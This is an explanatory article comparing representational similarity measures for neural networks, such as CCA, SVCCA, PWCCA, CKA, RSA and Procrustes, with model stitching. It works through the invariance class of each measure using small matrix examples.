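# What representational similarity measures ignore, and when they agree with model stitching

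## Two ways to compare the insides of neural networks

Representational similarity measures and model stitching are two families of methods for comparing what happens inside artificial neural networks. Two networks can perform the same task equally well, and these methods test whether they also process the input in similar ways. A similarity measure reduces recordings of the activity inside both networks to a score. Model stitching joins the lower part of one network to the upper part of the other and checks whether the hybrid can still perform the task. The two approaches can disagree about the same pair of networks. One mathematical cause is that each approach ignores certain differences between networks, and not always the same ones.

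A neural network is a chain of functions called layers. The first layer takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and turns it into a list of numbers. Each later layer turns the previous list into a new one, until the last layer gives the output, such as a probability for each of ten kinds of object. Each position in a list is a unit, or neuron, and the number at that position for a given input is the unit's activation. To study a layer, a researcher feeds the network a fixed set of inputs and records the layer's activations in a table called the representation matrix, with one row per input and one column per unit. For example, 10,000 photographs and a layer of 512 units give a matrix with 10,000 rows and 512 columns.

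### Why the columns do not line up

Suppose the researcher records a second matrix from another network processing the same photographs. The rows match, because row 40 belongs to the same photograph in both matrices. The columns don't match, because nothing fixes the meaning of a column in the middle of a network. They would match at the output layer. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) points out that an output column has a fixed meaning, such as the score for "truck", in every network trained on the task.

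The reason is easiest to see in a network with one hidden layer, whose output is

$$f(x) = \sum_j a_j \, \sigma(w_j \cdot x + b_j).$$

Unit $j$ takes a weighted sum of the input, adds a constant $b_j$, applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$ (often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero), and passes the result on with outgoing weights $a_j$. Because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms, reordering the units along with their weights and constants leaves the network's function unchanged and only reorders the columns of its representation matrix. All 3,628,800 orderings of ten units, for example, compute the same function. The same holds for each hidden layer of a deeper network. *A Graph Meta-Network for Learning on Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) credits this observation to Hecht-Nielsen (1990).

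*A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) proves that if the initial weights in each layer are drawn independently from one distribution, training is equally likely to arrive at every reordered copy of a given network. Column 7 in one run is therefore no more likely to correspond to column 7 in the next run than to column 212.

In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) replaced the first layers of AlexNet, an image classifier, with the first layers of another network trained on the same ImageNet photographs. With no adjustment between the two parts, the hybrid misclassified more than 99% of the test images, compared with 43% for the intact AlexNet. When they fitted a linear map to convert the new layers' output into the coordinates that AlexNet's remaining layers used, the error fell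 to between 43% and 50%, depending on how many layers they had replaced.

Networks that compute the same function can differ in more than the order of their units. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, altered small one-hidden-layer networks without changing the output for any input. The simplest alteration adds a unit whose outgoing weights are all zero. This unit does not affect the output, but it adds a column to the representation matrix and so changes the distances between rows. By adding such a unit, duplicating it and rescaling the copies, they moved the geometry of one network towards that of a network computing a different function. They also constructed networks that compute the same function but whose tables of similarities between rows are nearly uncorrelated. Trained networks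 need not differ this much, since the paper also gives conditions under which choosing the smallest weights that compute the function makes the geometry unique. Still, a researcher who compares two representation matrices has to decide which differences should count.

### A score from recordings, or a test by substitution

A correlational measure is a similarity score computed from recorded activations alone. It takes two representation matrices $X$ and $Y$ and returns a number $m(X, Y)$, without running either network on altered activity. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) uses the term "correlational" for this kind of method, which includes many statistics besides the ordinary correlation coefficient.

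Neuroscientists met the problem of unmatched columns before machine learning researchers did, because a brain scan and a computer model have no units in common. *Representational similarity analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) proposed comparing rows instead. For each system, the researcher computes how much the responses to each pair of stimuli differ and puts the results in a square table, the representational dissimilarity matrix. Both tables have one row and one column per stimulus, whatever the number of units, so the researcher can correlate them directly without knowing which unit corresponds to which. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) calls this the "dissimilarity trick". Centered kernel alignment (CKA) also compares similarities between inputs, whereas Procrustes distance and canonical correlation analysis (CCA) use the best alignment between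 the two sets of columns.

To apply a causal measure, a researcher puts altered or foreign activity into a network and observes the output. In stitching, the researcher cuts a source network and a receiver network at a chosen layer, then keeps the lower layers of the source and the upper layers of the receiver, called the head $h_B$. A simple fitted map, the stitcher $s$, carries activations from the source to the head, while the weights of both networks stay frozen. If $r_A(x)$ and $r_B(x)$ are the activations of the source and receiver on input $x$, the intact receiver computes $h_B(r_B(x))$ and the stitched network computes $h_B(s(r_A(x)))$. The stitching penalty is the extra loss or error of the stitched network. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) state the underlying question as "can network B achieve its task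 using the representations of network A?"

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) dates from the 2008 paper, and Lenc and Vedaldi built the first stitched networks, which they called "Franken-CNNs", six years later. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced CKA as a way to compare neural networks and showed that it could identify corresponding layers in separately trained networks where CCA and its variants failed. In 2021, Csiszárik and colleagues returned to stitching and compared it with CKA. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak independently did the same that year in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*. Much of this literature calls the two notions "representational" and "functional" similarity, but Klabunde and colleagues use "functional" mainly for comparisons of the outputs of two intact networks,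 without passing activity from one to the other.

Stitching is called "causal" because it is an intervention. The researcher changes the activity at one point, holds everything above that point fixed, and observes the output. A correlational score involves no intervention. If the units of two networks responded strongly to the brightness of a photograph, but neither head used brightness to name the object, their recordings could agree closely without the agreement having any bearing on how either network classifies anything. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) similarly notes that RSA, CKA and Procrustes were never meant to establish that two systems share a mechanism. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) notes that CKA and RSA also provide no way to convert one network's activations into the other's. A stitcher does provide this conversion.

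A low stitching penalty shows that, for this task and these inputs, at least one of the allowed maps turns the source's activations into something the receiver's head can use. The source must therefore have kept the information the head needs, in a form the map can extract. The penalty doesn't show whether the source's own upper layers use that information, or whether stitching would work in the other direction. For example, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) point out in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* that a layer's input always stitches to its output, because the layer itself can serve as the stitcher, but the reverse map may not exist if the layer has discarded information.

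A successful stitch also does not show that the two networks solve the task in the same way. Grant observes that a stitcher needs to produce only a small set of adequate activations for each behaviour. In an extreme case, a map that sent every cat photograph to the same adequate "cat" vector would pass the test, even if the two networks represented the differences among cats very differently. This worry has experimental support. Smith and colleagues found in 2025 that networks trained to rely on different visual cues could still be stitched together, according to *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2025). A failed stitch is ambiguous too, because the allowed maps may have been too restrictive or the fitting may have gone wrong.

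### Transformations, groups and invariance

Both approaches depend on a choice of which differences to disregard, and that choice has a precise form. A transformation $T$ is a rule that does the same thing to every row of a representation matrix $X$; write $XT$ for the result. A set of transformations is a group if it contains the identity (which changes nothing), every composition of its members and every inverse. Invariance then takes one line:

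A measure $m$ is invariant to $G$ when $m(XT, Y) = m(X, Y)$ for every $T$ in $G$.

The equation has to hold for all matrices $X$ and $Y$. A symmetric measure is then also invariant to the same transformations of $Y$. This may not be true of an asymmetric measure; for example, Kornblith and colleagues list linear regression as invariant to all invertible linear maps of one matrix but not of the other.

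The invertible transformations that never change a measure's score make up its invariance class, which is always a group. If a score never changes under $T$, it never changes under $T^{-1}$ either, because $m(XT^{-1}, Y) = m(XT^{-1}T, Y) = m(X, Y)$. Applying two such transformations in turn doesn't change the score either.

With only two units, each input's activations form a point in the plane, so the common types of map are easy to picture. Suppose a photograph of a cat gives activations (3, 1), one of a dog gives (3, 3), and one of a truck gives (0, 2).

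| Map | Cat | Dog | Truck | Distance, cat to dog | Distance, cat to truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | (3, 3) | (0, 2) | 2 | 3.2 |
| Swap the units | (1, 3) | (3, 3) | (2, 0) | 2 | 3.2 |
| Quarter turn | (−1, 3) | (−3, 3) | (−2, 0) | 2 | 3.2 |
| Double everything | (6, 2) | (6, 6) | (0, 4) | 4 | 6.3 |
| Stretch unit 2 tenfold | (3, 10) | (3, 30) | (0, 20) | 20 | 10.4 |
| The same stretch, then add 5 to unit 1 | (8, 10) | (8, 30) | (5, 20) | 20 | 10.4 |

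A permutation reorders the units. With two units, the only reordering is a swap, which reflects the plane across its diagonal. An orthogonal map is any rotation or reflection. It can mix the units, so that a new unit combines several old ones, but it preserves all lengths and angles. Isotropic scaling multiplies every activation by the same positive number, which changes the size of the cloud of points but not its shape. An invertible linear map can also stretch one direction more than another or slant the plane, but it cannot flatten the plane onto a line. An invertible affine map, the kind that can belong to a group, is an invertible linear map followed by a shift of every point by the same amount.

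The permutations lie inside the orthogonal maps, the orthogonal maps inside the invertible linear maps, and those inside the affine maps. Each group is strictly larger than the one before it, because a quarter turn is not a permutation, a stretch does not preserve lengths, and a shift moves the origin, which no linear map does. Isotropic scaling by any factor other than one is an invertible linear map but not an orthogonal one. A measure that is invariant to a group is also invariant to every smaller group inside it. Kornblith and colleagues point out that a measure invariant to both orthogonal maps and the separate rescaling of individual units is invariant to every invertible linear map, because any such map factors into a rotation or reflection, a stretch along the axes, and another rotation or reflection.

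Researchers disagree about whether a stretch should count as a real difference. In the table, the stretch makes the truck, rather than the dog, the cat's nearest neighbour, but the next layer can cancel the stretch by dividing one set of weights by ten. In general, if the next layer multiplies the activations $X$ by a weight matrix $W$, replacing $X$ with $XA$ and $W$ with $A^{-1}W$, for any invertible matrix $A$, leaves the product $XW$ unchanged. Raghu and colleagues argued in 2017 that a good measure should therefore ignore all invertible linear maps. Kornblith and colleagues replied that training is sensitive to such maps, and that distances between inputs are useful and consistent across networks. They preferred a measure that ignores only orthogonal maps and isotropic scaling.

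### Two sets of maps, two verdicts

Model stitching has its own set of maps, the stitching family, which the experimenter chooses. Bansal and colleagues note that if the family consists of permutations or orthogonal maps, the penalty is invariant to those same maps. The family does not have to be a group, because a general linear stitcher may multiply a useless unit by zero, and that map has no inverse.

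If the source has the original cat, dog and truck activations and the receiver has the quarter-turned ones, a measure that ignores rotations gives the pair a perfect score. But a stitcher that can only swap units cannot produce the negative numbers on which the receiver's head was trained, so the stitched network may well fail. If the receiver has the stretched activations instead, the rotation-invariant measure gives a less than perfect score, but an affine stitcher can multiply unit 2 by ten, and the head then works exactly as before. Both disagreements come from which maps the measure ignores and which the stitcher can apply, and they would arise between any two networks with these activations.

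If a measure ignores exactly the transformations that a stitcher may use, the disagreements just described disappear, but others may remain. Klabunde and colleagues warn that similarity of activations and similarity of behaviour need not correlate in general. One reason may be that a score computed from the whole matrix includes activity that the head never uses, as with the zero-weight units of Theiss and colleagues.

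## What each similarity measure ignores

The invariance class of a similarity measure follows from its formula, usually in a line or two of algebra. Published tables of these classes disagree in places, so the proofs are worth going through. Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) group regression and permutation matching with CCA and Procrustes distance, which fit a map between units, and separate them from RSA and CKA, which compare tables of pairwise similarities between inputs.

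Four inputs and two units are enough to tell the measures apart. Let

$$X=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\-1&0\\0&1\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The four inputs lie at the corners of a square. Three other matrices, recorded on the same inputs, will serve for comparison:

- The rotated copy is $X$ turned by 45 degrees, with rows (0.71, 0.71), (−0.71, −0.71), (−0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71).
- The stretched copy is $X$ with its first column tripled, with rows (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1).
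- The half-match has rows (1, 1), (−1, 1), (0, −1) and (0, −1). Its first unit duplicates the first unit of $X$, and its second unit is uncorrelated with both units of $X$.

The formulas below assume that every column has mean zero, as in these matrices. With real recordings, the researcher first subtracts each unit's mean. The measure then ignores any shift applied equally to all the points, so the remaining question is which linear maps it ignores.

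If a measure ignores $T$, then $m(XT, X) = m(X, X)$, so $XT$ and $X$ must score as well as two identical matrices. Knowing which pairs get a perfect score therefore limits which transformations the measure can ignore, and this shortens several of the proofs.

### Regression and the CCA family

Linear regression predicts each unit of $X$ from a weighted sum of the units of $Y$. The researcher fits the weights by least squares, adds up the squared errors over all units and inputs, and reports the fraction of the variance of $X$ that the fit explains:

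$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\min_B\lVert X-YB\rVert^2}{\lVert X\rVert^2}=\frac{\lVert Q_Y^{\top}X\rVert^2}{\lVert X\rVert^2}.$$

Here $\lVert X\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $X$. The columns of $Q_Y$ have length one, are perpendicular to each other, and span the same space as the columns of $Y$.

Applying any invertible linear map $A$ to the predictor $Y$ does not change $R^2$, because the weights $A^{-1}B$ applied to $YA$ give the same fit as $B$ applied to $Y$. For the target $X$, $R^2$ is invariant only to orthogonal maps, which preserve sums of squares, and isotropic scaling, which multiplies both sums by the same factor. Stretching the target changes $R^2$ because it changes each unit's share of the variance. The half-match predicts the first unit of $X$ perfectly and the second not at all, so $R^2$ is 0.5. If the stretched copy replaces $X$ as the target, the first unit has 18/20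 of the variance, and $R^2$ rises to 0.9. Klabunde and colleagues list regression as invariant only to orthogonal maps, isotropic scaling and shifts, because their definition transforms both matrices at once.

Canonical correlation analysis removes this asymmetry. It looks for a weighted sum of the units of $X$ and a weighted sum of the units of $Y$ that correlate with each other as strongly as possible. Their correlation is $\rho_1$. It then looks for the best pair among the sums uncorrelated with those already found, which gives $\rho_2$, and so on up to the number of units $p$ in the smaller layer. Mean CCA is the average:

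$$\bar\rho=\frac1p\sum_{i=1}^{p}\rho_i .$$

In practice, a program computes $Q_X$ and $Q_Y$, then calculates the $\rho_i$ as the singular values of $Q_X^{\top}Q_Y$. The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches space along its principal directions. Some authors average the squares $\rho_i^2$ instead, which does not change the class of transformations the measure ignores.

CCA ignores every invertible affine map of either matrix. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) calls CCA invariant to affine maps in its main text, but its appendix proves this only for orthogonal maps and scaling. To prove the general case, let $A$ be any invertible matrix. Any weighted sum $Xw$ of the original units equals $(XA)(A^{-1}w)$, a weighted sum of the transformed units, so CCA searches over the same candidates before and after the transformation and finds the same correlations.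 Adding a constant doesn't change a correlation either, so the result holds for affine maps as well as linear ones.

The only transformations mean CCA ignores are affine maps. For $X$ and a transformed copy to have a mean CCA of 1, every unit of the copy must be a weighted sum of the original units plus a constant, and a transformation that meets this condition for every possible set of inputs is affine. Between $X$ and the half-match, the correlations are 1 and 0, so mean CCA is 0.5, and stretching either unit of $X$ doesn't change it.

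Raghu and colleagues saw a drawback in this indifference to size. Suppose layer A has 50 directions, and layers B and C each have 200, including those 50. The other 150 directions are noise in B and useful signals in C. CCA gives A the same score with B as with C. Their remedy, singular vector CCA (SVCCA), adds a step. The researcher decomposes each matrix into perpendicular directions ordered by variance, keeps just enough of them to account for 99% of the variance, and runs CCA on what remains:

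$$\mathrm{SVCCA}(X,Y)=\bar\rho(\tilde X,\tilde Y),$$

where $\tilde X$ and $\tilde Y$ are the truncated matrices.

Orthogonal maps and isotropic scaling preserve each direction's share of the variance, so SVCCA ignores both. Stretching some directions more than others can push a direction across the 99% threshold. If the first unit of $X$ grows a hundredfold, the second unit's share of the variance falls to 0.01% and SVCCA discards it. The remaining unit matches the half-match perfectly, so the score rises from 0.5 to 1. Stretching the second unit by the same factor instead lowers the score to 0. Any linear map that stretches directions unevenly will change the score in this way for some matrix, so SVCCA ignores only orthogonal maps, isotropic scaling and shifts for every matrix. Kornblith and colleagues state that SVCCA ignores an invertible linear map only if the map leaves the retained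 subspace unchanged.

The effect shows up in real networks. Raghu and colleagues compared batch normalization layers, which rescale each unit separately, with the layers just before them. They found SVCCA scores slightly below perfect and attributed the gap to a change in which directions made up 99% of the variance.

They also found that truncation often reduces a network's accuracy only slightly. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, restricting a 512-unit layer to its first 25 SVCCA directions gave nearly the same accuracy as using the whole layer. Csiszárik and colleagues agree that CCA overweights small, noisy directions, but found that the variance along a principal direction does not correspond directly to how much information it carries.

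Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which Morcos (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, introduced, keeps every direction and replaces the plain average with a weighted one:

$$\mathrm{PWCCA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_i\alpha_i\rho_i}{\sum_i\alpha_i},\qquad \alpha_i=\sum_j|\langle h_i,x_j\rangle|.$$

Here $h_i$ is the $i$-th weighted sum that CCA found in $X$, scaled to length one, and $x_j$ is the $j$-th column of $X$. A sum that accounts for much of the activity in $X$ gets a large weight. For $X$ and the half-match, the two weights are equal, and the score is 0.5. For the stretched copy and the half-match, the weights are in the ratio 3 to 1, and the score is 0.75.

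PWCCA uses $Y$ only in the CCA step, so it ignores every invertible linear map of $Y$. It ignores far fewer maps of $X$. Kornblith and colleagues list it as not invariant to orthogonal maps. This is because each weight $\alpha_i$ is a sum of absolute values, which a rotation can change. A 45-degree rotation takes (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71), raising the sum of absolute entries from 1 to 1.41, and takes (0.71, 0.71) to (0, 1), lowering the sum from 1.41 to 1. The same rotation can therefore raise one weight and lower another. Klabunde and colleagues also list PWCCA as not invariant to permutations, but this seems to be a mistake, because reordering the units of $X$ only reorders the terms in each $\alpha_i$. Flipping a unit's sign has no effect either. The linear maps of $X$ that PWCCA ignores are permutations, sign changes and isotropic scaling, since only these multiply the sum of absolute entries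 of every vector by the same factor.

Replacing the absolute values with squares, and $\rho_i$ with $\rho_i^2$, restores invariance to rotation. Kornblith and colleagues proved that the result equals the regression $R^2$ of $X$ on $Y$. With the stretched copy and the half-match, the squared weights are in the ratio 9 to 1, which gives the 0.9 found above.

### When units are at least as many as inputs

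Kornblith and colleagues proved that any measure that ignores all invertible linear maps will fail to distinguish between layers that have at least as many units as there are inputs.

Suppose $X$ and $Y$ each have $n$ rows and $p \ge n$ columns, and the rows of each are linearly independent, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others. We can add rows below $X$ and $Y$ to get square, invertible matrices $X'$ and $Y'$. Then $A = X'^{-1}Y'$ is invertible and $X'A = Y'$. The first $n$ rows of this equation are $XA = Y$. Any measure that ignores multiplication by an invertible matrix therefore gives $X$ and $Y$ the same score against any third matrix.

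With 500 photographs and a layer of 512 units, for example, $X$ could come from a trained network and $Y$ from a random number generator, and no such measure could tell them apart. Mean CCA between them would be 1. (Subtracting the column means lowers the bar slightly, to $n-1$ units.)

The problem grows gradually as the number of units $p$ approaches the number of inputs $n$. For two unrelated layers filled with independent Gaussian noise, the average squared canonical correlation is about $p/n$. With 512 units, it is about 0.51 for 1,000 photographs and 0.05 for 10,000. Convolutional networks easily reach $p = n$ if the researcher counts each channel at each image position as a separate unit. A layer with 64 channels on a 32-by-32 grid then has 65,536 units, more than the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10.

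Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. For each layer, they checked whether the most similar layer in another copy was the one at the same depth. The layers matched 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, 45.4% with regression, at most 15.1% with SVCCA, 11.1% with PWCCA and at most 10.6% with CCA.

Those numbers are often quoted against CCA, but a second test in the same paper gave a different result. It used Transformers trained to translate English into German, and compared their layers on 75,804 tokens (words or pieces of words), many more than the number of units in a layer. The version of CCA that averages squared correlations picked the right layer 88% to 95% of the time, and linear CKA did so 74% to 96% of the time, depending on where in each layer the activations came from. So a measure that is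 invariant to all invertible linear maps can still work well when there are many more inputs than units.

Researchers disagree about whether a similarity measure should be invariant to invertible linear maps. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) points out that batch normalization applies such a map and changes what the network does, so perhaps a measure should detect it. The choice depends on whether the researcher wants to know what the next layer could extract if its weights were adjusted or what it extracts with its current weights.

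### CKA and RSA

Linear CKA begins with the Gram matrix $XX^{\top}$, a square table whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the dot product of the activations for inputs $i$ and $j$. The researcher computes this table for both networks, treats each as one long list of numbers, and takes the cosine of the angle between the lists:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle XX^{\top},YY^{\top}\rangle}{\lVert XX^{\top}\rVert\,\lVert YY^{\top}\rVert}=\frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert}.$$

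The second form gives the same number from dot products between units, and is cheaper when there are fewer units than inputs.

If $U$ is an orthogonal map, then $UU^{\top}$ is the identity, so $(XU)(XU)^{\top} = XUU^{\top}X^{\top} = XX^{\top}$. The Gram matrix does not change, so the score does not either. Multiplying $X$ by a constant multiplies the Gram matrix by the constant's square, which cancels in the cosine. Conversely, a cosine of 1 between the Gram matrices of $X$ and $XA$ requires $XAA^{\top}X^{\top} = c\,XX^{\top}$ for some positive $c$. If the columns of $X$ are linearly independent, then $AA^{\top}$ is $c$ times the identity, so $A$ is an orthogonal map times a scaling factor.

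CKA ignores orthogonal maps, isotropic scaling and shifts, but no other linear maps. Any two matrices with a CKA of 1 differ only in these ways, after adding columns of zeros to the narrower one. This follows from a classical fact, cited in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026), that two sets of vectors with the same Gram matrix are rotations or reflections of each other.

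In the four-input example, the rotated copy has the same Gram matrix as $X$, so its CKA with $X$ is 1. For the stretched copy, the dot products between units are 6 and 2, and their squares sum to 40. Dividing by the denominator, $\sqrt{8}\times\sqrt{328}\approx 51.2$, gives a CKA of 0.78.

Kornblith and colleagues showed how CKA relates to CCA. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance of $X$ along its $i$-th principal direction (up to a constant factor) and $u_i$ the pattern of that direction across inputs, scaled to length one. Let $\mu_j$ and $v_j$ be the same for $Y$. Then

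$$\frac1p\sum_i\rho_i^2=\frac1p\sum_{i,j}\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2,\qquad
\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\mu_j\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}.$$

CCA and CKA both compare every principal direction of $X$ with every principal direction of $Y$. CCA counts all the comparisons equally, while CKA weights them by variance. If the two layers have the same number of units and are rescaled so that all directions have equal variance, CKA equals the average squared canonical correlation.

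CKA can also use a nonlinear kernel instead of the dot product. The common Gaussian kernel, $\exp(-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$, depends only on distances, so rotations still have no effect. Isotropic scaling changes the score unless the researcher sets the width $\sigma$ in proportion to the distances in the data, as Kornblith and colleagues did.

RSA, which correlates the distances between inputs in the two networks, leaves more open:

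$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y)=\mathrm{corr}\big(\{d(x_i,x_j)\}_{i<j},\ \{d(y_i,y_j)\}_{i<j}\big).$$

*ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, defines RSA using an inner function that compares inputs and an outer function that compares the resulting tables. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) notes that RSA fixes neither function, whereas CKA and Procrustes fix both. RSA therefore has no single invariance class.

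The choice of distance determines which maps leave the table unchanged. Rotations, reflections and shifts preserve Euclidean distances. Correlation distance, which is common in brain imaging, is one minus the correlation between two rows across units, and a rotation can change it. The first row of $X$ is (1, 0), which has a well-defined correlation with (0, 1). In the rotated copy, that row is (0.71, 0.71), and its correlation with any other row is undefined because its entries are equal.

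The correlation then determines which changes to the table affect the score. Pearson correlation stays the same if all distances grow by the same factor or the same amount. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) notes that CKA ignores only a common factor. Spearman correlation, the usual choice in RSA, uses only the rank order of the distances, so it ignores any change that preserves that order.

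Spearman RSA can also ignore changes that no linear map of the activations produces. For example, suppose one network has a single unit with activations 0, 1 and 3 on three inputs, and a second network's single unit has activations 0, 1 and 10 on the same inputs. The distances between inputs are 1, 2 and 3 in the first network and 1, 9 and 10 in the second. They are in the same order, so Spearman RSA is 1. No affine map takes 0, 1 and 3 to 0, 1 and 10, and both CKA (0.94) and CCA (0.97) are below 1. RSA therefore ignores a difference that CCA detects, although CCA is invariant to more linear maps than RSA is.

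These extra changes do not enlarge the invariance class as the previous section defined it, because they depend on the inputs. With a fourth input, the same change to the unit might change the order of the distances. A rule that preserved the order of distances for every possible set of points would have to keep equal distances equal. By a theorem of Beckman and Quarles, it would have to be a rotation or reflection combined with a uniform scaling and a shift. Spearman RSA with Euclidean distance therefore has the same invariance class as CKA, but on any particular set of inputs, more changes can leave its score the same.

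For one combination of choices, RSA and CKA are the same measure. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, proved that linear CKA equals RSA with squared Euclidean distances, provided the researcher centres both distance tables and compares them by their cosine. Centring a table means adjusting it so that every row and every column adds up to zero. The squared distance between inputs $i$ and $j$ is

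$$D_{ij}=K_{ii}+K_{jj}-2K_{ij},$$

where $K = XX^{\top}$. The first term is constant along each row and the second along each column, so centring removes both. What remains is $-2$ times the centred Gram matrix, and a factor common to both tables does not affect their cosine.

Centring changes the score. For $X$ and the stretched copy, the cosine of the squared distance tables is 0.84 without centring and 0.78 with it. Pearson correlation, which subtracts one overall mean instead of row and column means, gives 0.45. Williams also shows that for three inputs in a plane, the uncentred cosine cannot fall below 1/3, even when CKA is 0. The equivalence extends to kernels such as the Gaussian, for which the matching version of RSA preserves differences among small distances and shrinks those among large ones. The equivalence does not extend to Spearman correlation.

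### Procrustes distance and permutation matching

Orthogonal Procrustes looks for the rotation or reflection that brings $X$ as close as possible to $Y$, and reports the distance that remains:

$$d(X,Y)=\min_{Q}\lVert XQ-Y\rVert=\sqrt{\lVert X\rVert^2+\lVert Y\rVert^2-2\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_*}.$$

The minimum is over all orthogonal maps $Q$, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of the singular values. The singular value decomposition $X^{\top}Y = U\Sigma V^{\top}$ gives the best map directly as $Q = UV^{\top}$. Here $X^{\top}Y$ is the table of dot products between units, $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal, and $\Sigma$ holds the singular values.

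The proof of invariance uses only the fact that orthogonal maps form a group. If we first rotate $X$ by $U$, we minimize over the maps $UQ$ instead of $Q$. These are the same set of maps, so the minimum is the same.

The distance does not ignore isotropic scaling. Tripling all of $X$ puts it at a distance of 4 from the original, farther than the stretched copy, which is at 2.83. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, also define a version based on an angle, whose cosine is

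$$\cos\theta=\frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_*}{\lVert X\rVert\,\lVert Y\rVert}.$$

This Procrustes cosine also ignores scaling. It equals 1 only if an orthogonal map and a scaling turn $X$ into $Y$ exactly, so it ignores the same class of transformations as CKA. Both versions start by subtracting the column means. Klabunde and colleagues list the plain Procrustes distance, which skips that step, as sensitive to shifts.

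The rotated copy has a Procrustes cosine of 1. For the stretched copy, the singular values of $X^{\top}Y$ are 6 and 2, and the cosine is $8/(2\sqrt{20})\approx 0.89$. CKA used the same two singular values but added their squares. The squared singular values of $X^{\top}Y$ are also the nonzero eigenvalues of $XX^{\top}YY^{\top}$, so the Procrustes cosine, like CKA, depends only on the two Gram matrices. Procrustes distance could therefore equally well be grouped with the measures that compare tables. Williams reports that Harvey and colleagues showed it is equivalent, after a simple transformation, to normalized Bures similarity, which is one of those measures.

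Permutation matching allows only one-to-one pairings of units:

$$d_P(X,Y)=\min_{\Pi}\lVert X\Pi-Y\rVert,$$

where $\Pi$ runs over all reorderings. The researcher again computes the table $X^{\top}Y$, and then picks one entry from each row and each column so that the total is as large as possible. There are far too many reorderings to try them all, but Williams and colleagues point out that this is the well-known linear assignment problem, which standard algorithms solve in time proportional to the cube of the number of units. Dividing the best total by $\lVert X\rVert\,\lVert Y\rVert$ gives the permutation cosine.

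Permutations also form a group, so by the same argument as for Procrustes, permutation matching ignores reorderings of the units. The permutation cosine also ignores isotropic scaling. It ignores no other linear map, because it equals 1 only when a reordering and a scaling turn one matrix into the other.

For the rotated copy, the table of dot products has 1.41 in three places and −1.41 in the fourth. Leaving the units in order gives a total of 2.83, and swapping them gives 0. The best permutation cosine is therefore 2.83/4, or 0.71.

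A popular variant pairs units by correlation. Klabunde and colleagues trace it to work by Li and colleagues, who paired each unit with the unit in the other network that it correlated with most strongly, then averaged the correlations. Klabunde and colleagues list it as invariant to permutations, isotropic scaling and shifts. But correlation normalizes the scale of each unit separately, so the score also stays the same when each unit is multiplied by a different positive factor. Correlation matching gives the stretched copy a score of 1, while the permutation cosine is 0.89.

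### Ignoring a difference and penalizing it

The table lists the linear maps that each measure ignores for every pair of matrices, and the measure's scores for $X$ against two of the other matrices.

| Measure | Linear maps ignored | Rotated copy | Stretched copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression $R^2$ | Predictor: all invertible; target: orthogonal, isotropic scaling | 1 | 1 |
| Mean CCA | All invertible | 1 | 1 |
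| SVCCA | Orthogonal, isotropic scaling | 1 | 1 |
| PWCCA | First matrix: permutations, sign changes, isotropic scaling; second: all invertible | 1 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | Orthogonal, isotropic scaling | 1 | 0.78 |
| RSA (Euclidean, Spearman) | Orthogonal, isotropic scaling | 1 | 0 |
| Procrustes cosine | Orthogonal, isotropic scaling | 1 | 0.89 |
| Permutation cosine | Permutations, isotropic scaling | 0.71 | 0.89 |
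| Correlation matching | Permutations, a positive factor for each unit | 0.71 | 1 |

A perfect score for one pair of representations does not establish that a measure is invariant to the map between them. SVCCA gives the stretched copy a 1 because tripling a unit does not push any direction across the threshold in this example. The result was different when the unit was stretched a hundredfold.

Scores below 1 are harder to interpret. CKA, the Procrustes cosine and Spearman RSA with Euclidean distance ignore exactly the same linear maps, yet they give the stretched copy scores of 0.78, 0.89 and 0. The zero arises partly because there are only six distances. In $X$, the two pairs of opposite corners are tied for the longest distance. In the stretched copy, one pair is the farthest apart and the other is the closest together, so their contributions to the rank correlation cancel. CKA and the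 Procrustes cosine are less erratic, but neither falls below 0.71 in this example, however far we stretch the first unit.

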